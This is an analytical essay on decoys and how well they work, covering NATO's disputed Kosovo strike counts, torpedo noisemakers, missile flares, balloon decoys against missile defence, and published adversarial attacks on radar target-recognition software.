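In July 1999, 35 experts under the U.S. Air Force general John Corley visited 429 locations in Kosovo and interviewed witnesses. Some pilots helped the investigators, who therefore had a good idea of what the pilots thought they had hit. Before an American assessment team left for Kosovo, for example, Haun, who had flown strikes there, gave it a detailed description of the vehicles he had attacked.

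The Independent reported how the team classified 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The team confirmed 26 as "catastrophic kills" on site and accepted another 67 based on several other sources. It attributed 19 to duplicate reports, could not confirm 60, and identified nine as strikes on decoys.

NATO's published assessment claimed 93 tank kills. Only 26 of these, about 28%, had been confirmed on site, and the other 67 were accepted on other evidence. The British defence secretary told Parliament that Clark had presented the assessment to NATO's governing council on 15 September and that NATO had published it the next day (Hansard, 1999).

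The following year, much lower figures appeared in the press. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001) gives them in full and says they became known after a thorough search of Kosovo.

| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 122 | 222 | 454 | 798 | Estimate as the bombing ended |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | 635 | Site visits and other evidence |
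| Lower count, reported from 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 52 | Losses found by a search on the ground |

StrategyPage, which is not a strong source, puts NATO's first estimate at 880 vehicles and guns, or about 80% of the Serbian total. Neither figure matches the Pentagon's. The figure of 14 tanks has better support because it appears in the title of an article that disputes it, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*.

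The two post-war tank counts differ less on wrecks than their totals suggest. NATO's team confirmed 26 kills on site, but the strikes it was checking included attacks on self-propelled guns, which look much like tanks. Those guns may have been classed as artillery in the lower count of 14, which would narrow the gap. Most of the disagreement is about the 67 strikes that NATO accepted on other evidence.

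### The dispute over the lower count

In May 2000, Newsweek published "The Kosovo Cover-Up", which alleged that Air Force investigators had suppressed a report and inflated the number of successful strikes. Michael Evans of The Times of London had already written that NATO had missed most of its ground targets.

NATO had explained the shortage of wrecks when it published its figures. Corley said that armies routinely "clean up the battlefield after the engagement", and that the Serbs had moved damaged vehicles to repair them or strip them for parts. This is plausible, and the Serbs had 11 weeks of bombing to do it. But surveyors who find an empty field can't easily tell whether a tank was hit and towed away or was never there.

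The gap is widest for artillery and mortars, with 389 in NATO's count and 20 in the lower one. Guns and mortars are generally lighter than tanks and easier to move, so the Serbs could have removed more of them. A small gun is also easier to misidentify from the air, and the missing wrecks are consistent with either explanation.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) denied that a report had been suppressed. According to the magazine, Newsweek had obtained a working draft by the part of the team assigned to examine damaged equipment and study the effects of different munitions. If so, the low figures were never meant to be a complete count of Serbian losses, though they would still show how few wrecks the investigators found.

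The writer of a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine gave a different account. He said the investigators who studied mobile targets had expected to brief NATO on their report, but "it was killed". He quoted Clark as telling another general that he could not go to NATO's political leaders and say "we made a mistake". The quotation is second-hand and the writer was arguing for the lower count, so the letter is far from proof.

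The magazine also called NATO's method conservative, because another 60 tanks had "probably" been hit but could not be confirmed. These appear to be the same 60 strikes that The Independent listed as impossible to confirm. The investigators' failure to find evidence of these hits does not make them probable.

Corley's office belonged to the Air Force, which had an interest in the result. The same office's request to a RAND programme funded by the Air Force led to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a broader assessment of the campaign. An interest in the outcome does not make a finding wrong, but NATO's higher count, unlike the Gulf War survey's conclusion about Scuds, was welcome to the people who had ordered the bombing.

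The lower count is best read as a minimum for losses because it leaves out anything the Serbs removed. NATO's figure of 93 tanks may be closer to the truth, but outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the evidence for each of the 67 strikes not confirmed by a wreck.

### Strikes on decoys in Kosovo

Several accounts say Serbian forces used decoys in Kosovo. Haun saw more of them as the war went on. The Los Angeles Times described fake tanks made of wood and draped with plastic sheeting, and Fisk reported fake guns and painted roads. The Independent's article on the report behind the lower count described dummy tanks built from black logs on old lorry wheels. It said that, from the air, the dummies were indistinguishable from real tanks, and that they took many more hits.

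NATO's team identified nine strikes on decoys among the 181 it checked. Excluding 19 duplicates, that is nine out of 162, or about 6%. The share would be 43% if all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, but that is very unlikely, since some presumably hit real vehicles or empty ground.

If NATO's count is right, the newspaper's claim that fake tanks took many more hits than real ones must be wrong, because NATO accepted 93 strikes on real targets, which leaves at most 69 that could have hit decoys. The claim is possible only if one also rejects the 67 strikes that NATO accepted without confirming them on site. Up to 136 of the 162 strikes, or 84%, could then have hit decoys, but only if every doubtful strike hit one. The range from 6% to 84% comes almost entirely from strikes whose targets are unknown.

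The team's figure of nine may well be too low. Burnt logs and plastic sheeting are easier to clear away than a tank, so the remains of some decoys had probably gone by July. The figure also covers only attacks on supposed tanks and self-propelled guns, not fake artillery or bridges. The Independent reported that the Serbs protected one important bridge by building a fake one out of polyethylene sheeting 300 metres away, which NATO "destroyed" many times. The newspaper did not say how many times, or whether the real bridge survived.

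## Weapon trials with torpedoes, heat-seeking missiles and missile defences

NATO's investigators in Kosovo never learned what 60 of the reported strikes had hit. Weapon trials avoid that problem because the testers place the decoy themselves and can see whether the weapon homes in on it. The longest record of such trials is for weapons that select their own target in the last part of their run: torpedoes that follow sound, missiles that follow heat, and interceptors that have to pick out a nuclear warhead in space. A decoy only has to fool the weapon's targeting system, because nobody checks the selected target before the weapon strikes.

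### How a torpedo followed propeller noise

In September 1943, German submarines began using the T5, a torpedo that steered itself towards the sound of a ship's propellers. The Germans intended it mainly for escorts, the warships that guarded convoys. Escorts were hard to hit with ordinary torpedoes because they were small, fast and often heading straight at the submarine, but their speed also made them loud. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a U.S. Navy study completed after the war, estimates that a torpedo could detect a ship moving at 15 knots from about five times as far away as the same ship at 7 knots.

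The T5 first ran straight towards the point where it should meet the ship. In one version, two hydrophones (underwater microphones) in its nose pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. A circuit compared their signals, and once one had about one and a half times the power of the other, the rudder swung hard over towards the louder side. On shots from ahead of the ship, the torpedo then kept turning until the other side became louder. It weaved towards the ship, and if it missed, it circled round for another pass.

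The T5 therefore used loudness within a band of frequencies as its proxy for a ship. NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, puts the frequency at around 24.5 kilohertz, well above human hearing, where an escort's propellers are loud at 10 to 18 knots. American engineers who measured captured T5s found them most sensitive at 27.5 kilohertz.

### Towed noisemakers

Allied navies already set off acoustic mines with two steel bars that knocked together as a ship towed them through the water. An adapted version, towed about 200 yards behind an escort, drew the T5 torpedo away from the propellers. The T5 detected only sound, so the decoy did not have to look like a ship. One late American model emitted about a thousand times as much sound power as a small escort at the frequency the T5 detected best.

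The Allies were ready early because they knew from intelligence by the beginning of 1943 that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo. According to Navy Office, Melbourne's *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (1944), the British designed Foxer, a pair of noisemakers towed side by side, three months before the first attack. They fitted it to a whole escort group 17 days after the first loss. Acoustics Today (2018) reports that Canadian scientists designed their version, CAT, in a single evening. Legion Magazine dates the first sea trial to 22 September, the day after work began.

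The German navy had less success with Allied radar, because it guessed wrong about how the Allies were finding its submarines. In early 1943, Allied aircraft began finding them with a radar whose wavelength was too short for the submarines' warning receivers to detect. The Germans spent that summer suspecting infrared detectors and covered submarines with a paint meant to absorb infrared, according to *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by OP-20-G, the U.S. Navy's codebreaking unit. The paint did not protect against radar, and aircraft went on sinking the submarines.

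### A trial that surprised its designers

Allied designers worried that if the torpedo could not detect sounds from behind, it might pass over the noisemaker, detect only the ship ahead and carry on to hit it. The British towed two noisemakers 100 yards apart so that the torpedo could always detect one of them. The Americans plotted the torpedo's likely paths and concluded that one loud noisemaker was enough, as long as the torpedo's sensitivity to sounds from behind was at least about a thousandth of its best sensitivity.

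In June 1944, American ships captured the submarine U-505 with two T5 torpedoes aboard. Measurements showed that the torpedoes were about 16,000 times less sensitive to sound from behind than to sound from their most sensitive direction. By the Americans' reasoning, some torpedoes might now get past a single noisemaker.

In October the Navy observed 20 runs with working T5s, and the noisemakers gave good protection. The torpedoes wove so widely as they approached that none passed directly over a noisemaker, so the dangerous situation never arose. Engineers worked out only after the war that the torpedoes wove because the clatter of steel pipes has sharper peaks than propeller noise, which at close range upset the circuit that compared left with right. The earlier analysis had treated the noisemaker as a very loud ship, but its sound differed from a ship's in a way that happened to improve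 protection.

The trial also showed that a torpedo fired from nearly straight ahead could hit the ship on its way to the noisemaker. One fired from 11 degrees off the bow did so, while three fired from about 20 degrees missed by at least 100 feet. The results supported the Navy's existing rule that captains should keep submarines at least 20 degrees off the bow.

These runs used only one of the two versions of the T5. The Navy study says the other version, which had a different amplifier, would have been well worth testing if the war had continued.

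### Counting hits without counting misses

Estimates of the T5's hit rate vary widely. In January 1945, the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin reported a rate of 43%, in a message that OP-20-G had access to. Gregory's *Surface Ships defences* cites German records of 77 hits from 464 shots, or 17%. NavWeaps says Germany used up about 640 T5s, and the U.S. Navy study counts 51 probable hits, for a hit rate of about 8%.

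The lower figures are more believable, because submarine crews claimed far more successes than they had. In the first convoy battle, a German war order listed 12 escorts as sunk, but the Allies had lost three. Crews that dived after firing often had only the sound of an explosion to go by, and a torpedo could explode in a ship's wake without hitting the ship.

The effect of the noisemakers on these rates is harder to establish. Navy Office, Melbourne listed 28 ships that the T5 had probably hit by May 1944. With two possible exceptions, none had been following the recommended tactics or towing a working British twin Foxer. The U.S. Navy study, which covers the whole war, makes the noisemakers look less effective. Of 32 anti-submarine ships hit, seven were towing noisemakers of some kind, another three were moving slowly to stay quiet, and 22 probably had no protection.

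Seven out of 32 is about 22%. The noisemakers cut the risk of a hit by about 70% if half of the escorts attacked were towing them, but made almost no difference if only a quarter were. Nobody recorded how many ships with noisemakers came under attack, because a torpedo that missed usually went unnoticed. The October trial is therefore better evidence that the noisemakers worked, although it cannot show how well crews used them in an Atlantic winter.

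Navy Office, Melbourne reports that some escorts had the towed gear but failed to use it for a long time. The gear was awkward to tow, limited a ship's speed and manoeuvres, and interfered with the sonar that escorts used to find submarines. It also alerted submarines to an approaching ship.

A noisemaker could protect a ship even without attracting a torpedo. The U.S. Navy study mentions a reported German order not to fire a T5 torpedo near a noisemaker unless the submarine was almost directly behind the target. If crews obeyed, noisemakers saved ships by discouraging submarines from firing.

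### From noise to echoes and wakes

German designers responded with the T11, which NavWeaps describes as less influenced by Foxer. After the war, navies developed torpedoes that send out a pulse of sound and detect the echo, according to NavWeaps' history of American anti-submarine torpedoes. These can find a silent target. A pair of clattering pipes returns only a small echo, so to fool them a decoy has to send back a pulse that resembles the reflection from a hull.

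Soviet designers later built torpedoes that follow a ship's wake, the long trail of bubbles and disturbed water behind it. A moving ship always leaves a wake, and a towed noisemaker does not produce a convincing one. Under detection theory, a wake would be a good signal to track because it is hard to suppress or counterfeit.

### Why early missiles chased flares

Heat-seeking missiles went through a similar contest. The American Sidewinder, which Taiwanese pilots first used in combat in 1958, had a detector that responded best to very hot objects. The hottest part of a jet that it could detect was the metal around the exhaust, so pilots had to fire from behind. A spinning disc with clear and opaque sections chopped the incoming radiation into pulses, whose timing showed which way to steer. The disc also helped filter out large warm areas such as clouds, but the missile could still home in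 on the sun.

This seeker had a single detector and produced no picture. If it detected two hot objects, it combined their signals and steered for a point between them, nearer the stronger one. The Navy study describes a T5 torpedo similarly heading for the "acoustic center of gravity" of two noisemakers. As a flare and an aircraft moved apart, the missile followed the stronger source and the weaker one left its field of view.

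A small flare cartridge can outshine a jet engine for a few seconds because the radiation from an ideal hot surface rises with the fourth power of its temperature. A flare burning at 2,000 kelvin gives off about 24 times as much radiation per square metre as exhaust metal at 900 kelvin.

### Colour, motion and shape

A seeker that compares two wavelengths can recognise the flare by that same high temperature, because hotter objects give off a larger share of their radiation at short wavelengths. For an ideal surface at 900 kelvin, the radiation at 2 micrometres is about 0.6 times as strong as at 4 micrometres. At 2,000 kelvin, it is about 4.5 times as strong. This ratio is the infrared equivalent of colour and does not depend on the flare's size or distance.

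A flare could match the aircraft's colour by burning cooler, but it would then need about 24 times the burning surface to stay as bright. Flare makers partly solved this with materials that radiate mostly at chosen wavelengths. Later versions of the American shoulder-fired Stinger missile made aircraft harder to imitate by comparing infrared with ultraviolet. Against a daytime sky, an aircraft is a dark spot in ultraviolet, while an ordinary flare is bright.

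A seeker can also use motion to tell a flare from an aircraft. A flare is light and has no engine, so the air slows it sharply as soon as it leaves the aircraft. Seekers can be built to reject any source that suddenly falls behind. To get past such a seeker, a flare needs a rocket motor or a shape that keeps it alongside the aircraft for a while, which makes it bulkier and more expensive.

Newer seekers, such as the one in the AIM-9X Sidewinder, which entered service in 2003, form a heat image. At long range, an aircraft and a flare both appear as dots. As the missile gets closer, the image shows the aircraft's wings and body while the flare remains a blob, so the seeker can use shape to distinguish them.

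Each time missile seekers began checking another property of their targets, flares had to match that property too. A flare with the brightness, colours, speed and shape of a real aircraft would be close to a small aircraft itself, and aircraft could not carry dozens of them. Some defenders therefore jam the seeker with a laser instead of imitating the target.

Flares may still work against better seekers, but nobody outside the military can tell. In June 2017, an American fighter fired an AIM-9X at a Syrian Su-22 and missed, then shot it down with a radar-guided missile. Many press accounts credited the Syrian pilot's flares for the miss, but the American pilot later said he had lost sight of the AIM-9X's smoke trail and did not know what had happened to the missile.

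### Soviet flares and an American missile

An American trial in 1987 shows how a test can mislead when the testers use their own country's decoys instead of the enemy's. John Manclark, who had commanded the U.S. squadron that secretly flew Soviet fighters, recalled that the AIM-9P, another Sidewinder, was very good at rejecting American flares. The squadron then obtained Soviet flares, with a dispenser from an aircraft shot down in Afghanistan, and the missile homed in on them.

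The Soviet flares burned dirtily and varied from one to the next. They differed from American ones in brightness, burning time and the way they separated from the aircraft. Manclark's explanation was that the designers had built the missile to reject American flares. The ability they had measured was real, but it did not carry over to a cruder decoy they had not seen. This is one officer's recollection, and he gave no numbers, but the comparison is unusually informative because only the decoy changed.

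### Why a balloon keeps pace with a warhead

Drag helps a missile distinguish a flare from an aircraft, but in space there is almost none. The engines of a long-range ballistic missile burn only for the first few minutes. The warhead then coasts above the atmosphere for about 20 minutes, along with the spent upper stage, various fragments and any decoys. Gravity pulls on an object of mass m with a force

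F = GMm ÷ r²

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is the distance to the Earth's centre. Acceleration is force divided by the object's own mass:

a = F ÷ m = GM ÷ r²

The object's mass has cancelled out, so a half-kilogram balloon and a one-tonne warhead released together at the same speed follow practically the same path. Even perfect radar tracking of both does not reveal which is which.

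The balloon and the warhead start to move differently when they re-enter the atmosphere. If they have the same size and shape but the balloon has 1/2,000 of the mass, drag slows the balloon 2,000 times as strongly. But a warhead falling at a typical speed and angle lands only about 40 seconds after it passes an altitude of 100 kilometres. A defence that waits for drag to separate the two can therefore protect only a small area around each interceptor site.

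The United States instead tries to hit warheads in space with the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a kill vehicle that finds its target with infrared sensors and destroys it by colliding with it. Since warheads and decoys can't be told apart by their paths, the system has to rely on other signs, such as temperature, brightness, radar echo and the way an object spins or wobbles.

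### The critics' case and the official reply

Sessler and colleagues (2000), in *Countermeasures*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that an opponent could defeat all of these. In their best-known example, the opponent hides the warhead inside one of many similar balloons. Because this makes the warhead look like a decoy, the opponent does not need decoys that imitate a warhead. If the defence cannot tell which of 20 balloons holds the warhead, it has to hit all 20, which would use up nearly half of today's interceptors on one missile.

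The study also considered hiding the warhead's heat behind a cold shroud, and splitting a biological weapon into many small bomblets soon after launch. It concluded that any country able to build a long-range missile could also build countermeasures of this kind. American intelligence agencies had similarly judged in 1999 that countries such as North Korea could have simple balloon decoys by the time those countries tested their missiles.

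A quarter of a century later, Lamb, Grego and colleagues (2025) reviewed the system for the American Physical Society in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, they judged that within 15 years the system will not be reliable against more than the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles. An earlier study for the society had also given a 15-year horizon, according to Thomas (2022) in *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable*. These opinions are not fully independent, because Steve Fetter worked on both the 2000 and the 2025 studies, and Laura Grego, a co-chair of the 2025 study, is affiliated with the Union of Concerned Scientists. The 2025 group also included Philip Coyle, once the Pentagon's chief weapons tester.

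The Pentagon organisation that became the Missile Defense Agency in 2002 replied that the first version of its system was meant to stop a few missiles with simple countermeasures, and that later versions would deal with harder ones. Officials also argued that decoys are more difficult to build and release in space than critics assume. They would not explain in public how the system tells objects apart, because an opponent could use the information.

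British experience gives the official argument some support. In the 1970s Britain developed Chevaline, a set of decoys and other changes to help its submarine-launched missiles get past the defences around Moscow. It took about a decade and cost around £1 billion, even though Britain already had nuclear weapons and American help. But Chevaline was far more elaborate than a few balloons, so its cost is weak evidence about the simplest decoys.

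The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Pentagon's test office has said the system can stop a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures", provided that all its radars and other sensors contribute. The critics concede that it has some chance against the simplest attacks. The two sides differ mainly over how reliable the system is and whether North Korea would limit itself to simple decoys.

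### Flight tests with decoys

Two test flights in 1997 and 1998 carried sensors past a mock warhead and about nine decoys without trying to hit anything. The GAO later reported that scientists who examined one contractor's software had found it well designed but warned that it might perform poorly if its advance information about the objects was wrong.

The first interception tests used fewer decoys. These are some of the better-documented ones:

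| Date | Released with the mock warhead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | One large balloon | Hit |
| January 2000 | One large balloon | Miss, after a cooling fault |
| July 2000 | One balloon, which failed to inflate | Miss, because the kill vehicle did not separate |
| July and December 2001 | One large balloon each time | Two hits |
| March 2002 | Three balloons | Hit |
| September 2006 and September 2007 | No decoys | Two hits |
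| December 2008 | Decoys, which failed to deploy | Hit |
| June 2014 and May 2017 | Countermeasures, with the details kept secret | Two hits |

From 1999 to 2023, the system hit its target in 12 of about 20 attempts. Most of the misses had causes unrelated to decoys, such as the faults in 2000.

In the October 1999 test, the decoy balloon was much brighter than the warhead. The kill vehicle drifted off course, detected the balloon first and then found the warhead nearby. Critics said the balloon had helped it by marking the right part of the sky. Testers also gave the system a description of the expected objects in advance. In the early tests, the mock warhead carried a radio beacon that helped direct the interceptor, because no suitable radar was in the right place. Officials said the kill vehicle did not use the beacon for its final approach.

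The agency began to classify details of its decoys in 2002. Classification hides the details from opponents but also prevents outsiders from judging whether later tests were harder. In a test in March 2019, the first of two interceptors hit the mock warhead. The second scanned the debris, detected no other warhead, and struck what the agency called the next "most lethal object" it could identify. The second interceptor clearly selected its target, but the public does not know how difficult that selection was.

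### What the tests leave open

A scripted test can prove that a kill vehicle is able to hit a small object in space, which many people once doubted. It can also prove that a system has a weakness, because one that fails against an easy decoy will not do better against a hard one. Success is weaker evidence of how the system will perform against an opponent. Testers know their decoy's signature and can supply it to the system, while an opponent can learn how the system works and choose a different signature. The AIM-9P, for example, would have passed repeated trials with American flares despite its weakness against other flares.

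A more demanding test would have a separate team design the decoys and keep them secret from the people who program the defence. The Pentagon has partly done this, in a programme where small teams with limited resources built countermeasures from public information. Most of the results are secret. Such a team cannot reproduce every option available to a foreign government, but its success rate would be a much better guide to how the defence would perform than a test against one bright balloon decoy.

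In June 2025 the Missile Defense Agency tested a new radar in Alaska built to distinguish warheads from other objects. The radar tracked a real missile target, but the system only simulated an interception. The test demonstrated tracking with live equipment, whereas balloon decoys complicate a different task, which is telling the warhead apart from other objects.

Critics remained unconvinced in 2026. The abstract of *The "Golden Dome"*, an American Physical Society talk from April, says the midcourse system "has yet to demonstrate reliable defense against a realistic threat". In the same month, *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) put American spending on ballistic missile defence over 70 years at more than $500 billion.

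Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a much larger defence. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would strike a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its decoys. The exhaust is so hot and bright that a balloon cannot imitate it, and a convincing decoy would have to be another large rocket. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and each satellite spends most of its orbit too far from the launch site to help, so the defence would need a great many satellites.

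Another approach is to accept that some decoys will look real. The next American interceptor is to carry several kill vehicles, so that one rocket can attack several suspicious objects. This makes a few good decoys less useful, even if the sensors are no better at recognising them. An opponent could respond by adding more balloons, and the outcome would then depend partly on whether a balloon costs less than a kill vehicle.

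## Experiments on machine-learning target recognition

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software usually learns its rule for identifying targets from labelled images, whereas engineers chose the properties, such as colour or speed, that missile seekers compare to reject flares. Laboratory experiments have shown that the learned rule often depends partly on the ground around a vehicle, and that small deliberate changes to an image can make the software mislabel it. Researchers appear to have made such changes to radar images only on computers. The best-known trials against working detectors survive only in brief or second-hand accounts.

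### Learning from labelled images

Most current ATR software uses a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on correctly labeled images. For each image, the network gives every possible label a score. A training program measures how far the scores are from the right answer, then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times, and the developers then test the network on images not used in training.

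During training, a network tends to pick up on anything in the images that helps it predict the label. If every picture of one tank shows it on gravel and every picture of another shows it on grass, the network can get every label right by recognising gravel. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Gravel becomes a proxy for the tank, much as ammonia was for soldiers, although nobody chose gravel as the cue. Testing won't expose the shortcut if the held-back images pair each tank with the same background.

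### The MSTAR benchmark

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes gathered along a flight path. It works at night and through cloud, but people find the images hard to read, so armed forces have a strong reason to automate the reading. Suitable training images are expensive to collect and often secret, so researchers still depend on MSTAR, a public set of radar images that DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. Its ten vehicle types are mostly Soviet-designed armour but include a truck and a bulldozer.

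Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, note that all the MSTAR images of a given target type show the same physical scene from different directions. A model can therefore learn to identify a target by its background, since every image of the T-72 tank, for example, shows the same ground. The vertical viewing angle also varies little. About 70% of the roughly 7,400 images they used were taken at one of two angles only two degrees apart, and seven of the ten types have no images from other angles.

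At each of those angles, successive images of a vehicle usually differ by less than two degrees in compass direction. A random split therefore puts near-identical images in both the training set and the test set. The five networks that Lemeire and colleagues trained on such a split scored between 98.8% and 99.7%. Those scores show that a network can recognise one particular T-72 in one particular field, which is much easier than recognising any T-72 anywhere.

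### How much comes from the background

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how far networks trained on MSTAR rely on clutter, the radar term for echoes from the surroundings. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly between the players who produced it. Here the two players are the vehicle's part of the image and the clutter. If v is how well the network recognises the vehicle from the parts it receives, the clutter's share is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the vehicle:

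clutter's contribution = ½ [v(clutter) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(vehicle)]

In a hypothetical example, a network gives the correct label a score of 10 with no image, 50 with only the clutter, 60 with only the vehicle and 99 with both. Clutter adds 40 points on its own and 39 when the vehicle is already present, an average of 39.5. The vehicle's average, calculated the same way, is 49.5. Clutter therefore accounts for 44% of the 89-point increase, although a test would show only that the network was correct and 99% confident.

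Using the same method, *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) estimated that clutter contributed 55.71% of one network's correct recognition of its training images, the highest figure among the networks compared. The paper calls the estimate rough. Dividing an image into "vehicle" and "clutter" also requires judgment, since a vehicle's shadow and the ground it has churned up are arguably evidence of the vehicle.

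*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) includes a heat map showing that the background influenced a network's answer more than the vehicle did. The paper illustrates the effect with one figure and does not measure the background's share of the influence, so the heat map cannot show how typical the effect is. The earlier Shapley estimates are better evidence that the problem exists, and they suggest that its size varies a good deal between networks.

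An opponent could benefit from this shortcut without knowing about it, by parking a tank on unfamiliar ground. The same error could also occur without an opponent. A tester who used only MSTAR-like images would miss both cases.

### What counts as an adversarial example

To make an adversarial example, which a machine-learning model misreads, an attacker typically adds a pattern of small changes, δ, to an image x whose correct label is y. The attacker looks for the changes that make the model's error as large as possible while keeping every pixel within a limit ε of its original value:

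maximise error( f(x + δ), y ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the network and can calculate how each pixel affects its error, using much the same calculation that developers use in training. An attacker without a copy can attempt a black-box attack, in which he prepares changes to the image on a substitute network and hopes that they transfer to the real one.

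Researchers usually measure success by taking the images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and calculating the share it labels wrongly afterwards. In the MSTAR experiments any wrong label counts, so causing the network to label a T-72 as a T-62 is a success, even though both are tanks and an air force would presumably bomb either. None of MSTAR's ten labels means "nothing here". A success rate of 80% therefore does not mean that 80% of vehicles would escape being bombed.

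### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues based their attack on the shortcut they had found. It warps the image slightly, and the background more than the vehicle. They tried it on eight networks, each of which scored above 96% on unaltered MSTAR images. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.1% for the best of eight existing methods. They concede that reproducing the distortion in a real radar's image "remains challenging" and mention deceptive jamming as a possible route.

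In April, three of the same researchers turned to ships in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026). They attacked detectors, which have to find each ship in a larger scene. This is closer to a military search than naming a vehicle that already fills the picture. When they weakened the echo from part of each ship in the image, the detector they had used to prepare the attack missed 41% of ships, up from 4%. False detections rose from 0.04 per image to about one, so the method had the effects of both concealment and decoys. It also worked, to varying degrees, on five other detectors that they had not used to prepare it.

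The study's comparison with older methods is less convincing. It placed its own patches using labels that gave the ships' true positions, but placed the older methods' patches at random. A patch that lands on open water is unlikely to hide a ship, however well designed it is. The evaluation also used only 100 test images.

Lemeire and colleagues simulated an attack that an opponent could in principle set up in the field with corner reflectors. A corner reflector is a set of metal plates that sends a radar pulse back the way it came, producing a bright spot in the image. Their program searched for arrangements of a few reflectors on and around a vehicle that would make a network mislabel it. Unlike earlier studies, theirs assumed that the attacker did not know exactly where the radar would be, so the program looked for an arrangement that worked from as many directions as possible.

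The best arrangement of reflectors fooled the network in 69.1% of views. Random arrangements that were equally visible from all sides fooled it in only 7.4%, so most of the effect came from exploiting the network's weaknesses and little from adding bright spots. Doubling the number of reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%. An arrangement prepared on one network could also fool another. This happened 76.9% of the time in one pairing, though some networks were fooled much less often.

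The rate reached 99.2% when the attacker knew the radar's exact position, but in that case the program tested each arrangement on the same single image it had used to design it. When the estimated angle could be wrong by up to 45 degrees, the rate fell to 47.3% for a version with one reflector. The very high figures in some earlier papers depend on assuming that the attacker knows the radar's exact position, which is unrealistic for an aircraft that can approach from anywhere, but less so for a satellite on a predictable orbit.

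| Study | Software and images | What the attacker knew | Result | Anything built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, warped images | Eight networks, MSTAR | The network | 78.6% mislabelled on average | No |
| Lemeire and colleagues, simulated reflectors | One network, MSTAR | The network and the radar's specifications, but not its position | 69.1% mislabelled | No |
| The same, position known | One network, MSTAR | All of the above and the exact position | Up to 99.2% mislabelled | No |
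| Zhang and colleagues, weakened echoes | One ship detector, SAR-Ship-Dataset | The detector and the ships' positions | Missed ships up from 4% to 41% | No |

### Whether anyone has done it with a real radar

Papers in this field often have "physical" in their titles, which can mislead because some use the word for any attack whose changes a real object might produce. Lemeire and colleagues write that "no attacks against SAR systems have been physically demonstrated", and that every evaluation of such attacks has been a simulation. They published the paper in November 2025 and kept the statement in a version finished no earlier than October 2026. Zhang's two papers from 2026 do not contradict it, because both altered only image files. The statement covers only published research, and a military that had successfully flown such a test would have good reasons not to disclose it.

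The gap in the public evidence is also narrow. Reflectors do fool radars, and Russia fits them to its unarmed drones for that purpose. But nobody has publicly shown that objects set out according to a computer's plan can make recognition software mislabel what a real SAR records as it flies past.

Attacks that work in simulation could fail in the field for several reasons. The reflector simulation adds the reflectors' echoes to the vehicle's, but it ignores pulses that bounce between the two and places where the vehicle would block the radar's view of a reflector. If the vehicle moves relative to the reflectors, someone has to set them out again. Some simulated attacks are doubtful even in theory. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) allowed artificial echoes inside the radar shadow behind a vehicle, where, as Lemeire and colleagues point out, there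 is no signal for an object to reflect.

Researchers have already physically attacked another kind of radio sensing, which detects what people are doing indoors from the way their bodies disturb radio signals. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, from November 2026, used an electronically adjustable reflecting panel in a laboratory to imitate recordings of someone walking, clapping and sitting down. The first experiment reproduced the signal for one radio link at one frequency at a time, and the paper acknowledges that matching many at once is harder. An attack on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) would probably require this, because SAR combines echoes across a band of frequencies and a long flight path. The experiment makes a physical attack on SAR more plausible, but the attacker controlled a device in the same room and could measure the signal being faked.

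### Printed patterns and ordinary cameras

Cameras are easier to attack because an attacker can print the altered pixels. In 2019 the Belgian researchers Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that person-detection software could miss someone holding a printed picture. The work closest to aerial targeting is *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), by Du, Chen and colleagues. They printed patterns, put them on or next to real cars, photographed the cars from above, and ran the photographs through a car detector. The patterns made the detector considerably less effective.

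Two of those researchers, Yee Wei Law and Tat-Jun Chin, later worked on the reflector simulation, so the lack of a SAR field trial is probably not due to ignorance of how to run one. A camera and a few cars cost much less than flying an imaging radar. Printing also gives the attacker direct control over what a camera records, whereas each bright point in a radar image depends on the shape, material and angle of the object that reflected the pulse.

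Du, Chen and colleagues used real objects and knew where every car was, so their results are stronger evidence than a simulation. However, they chose the detector and had time to prepare the pattern for it. They warned that weather, light, season and the distance to the camera make attacks on satellite images harder. Their experiment shows that a printed pattern can fool a detector viewing it from above, but provides little evidence about a military detector that the attacker has never seen.

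### Defences and how attackers adapted

The most common defence is to retrain the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Zhang and colleagues tested this on one of their eight networks. Retraining reduced the success rate of a standard attack, of the type used in the retraining, from 79.1% to 48.3%, but reduced that of their warping attack only from 81.7% to 63.0%.

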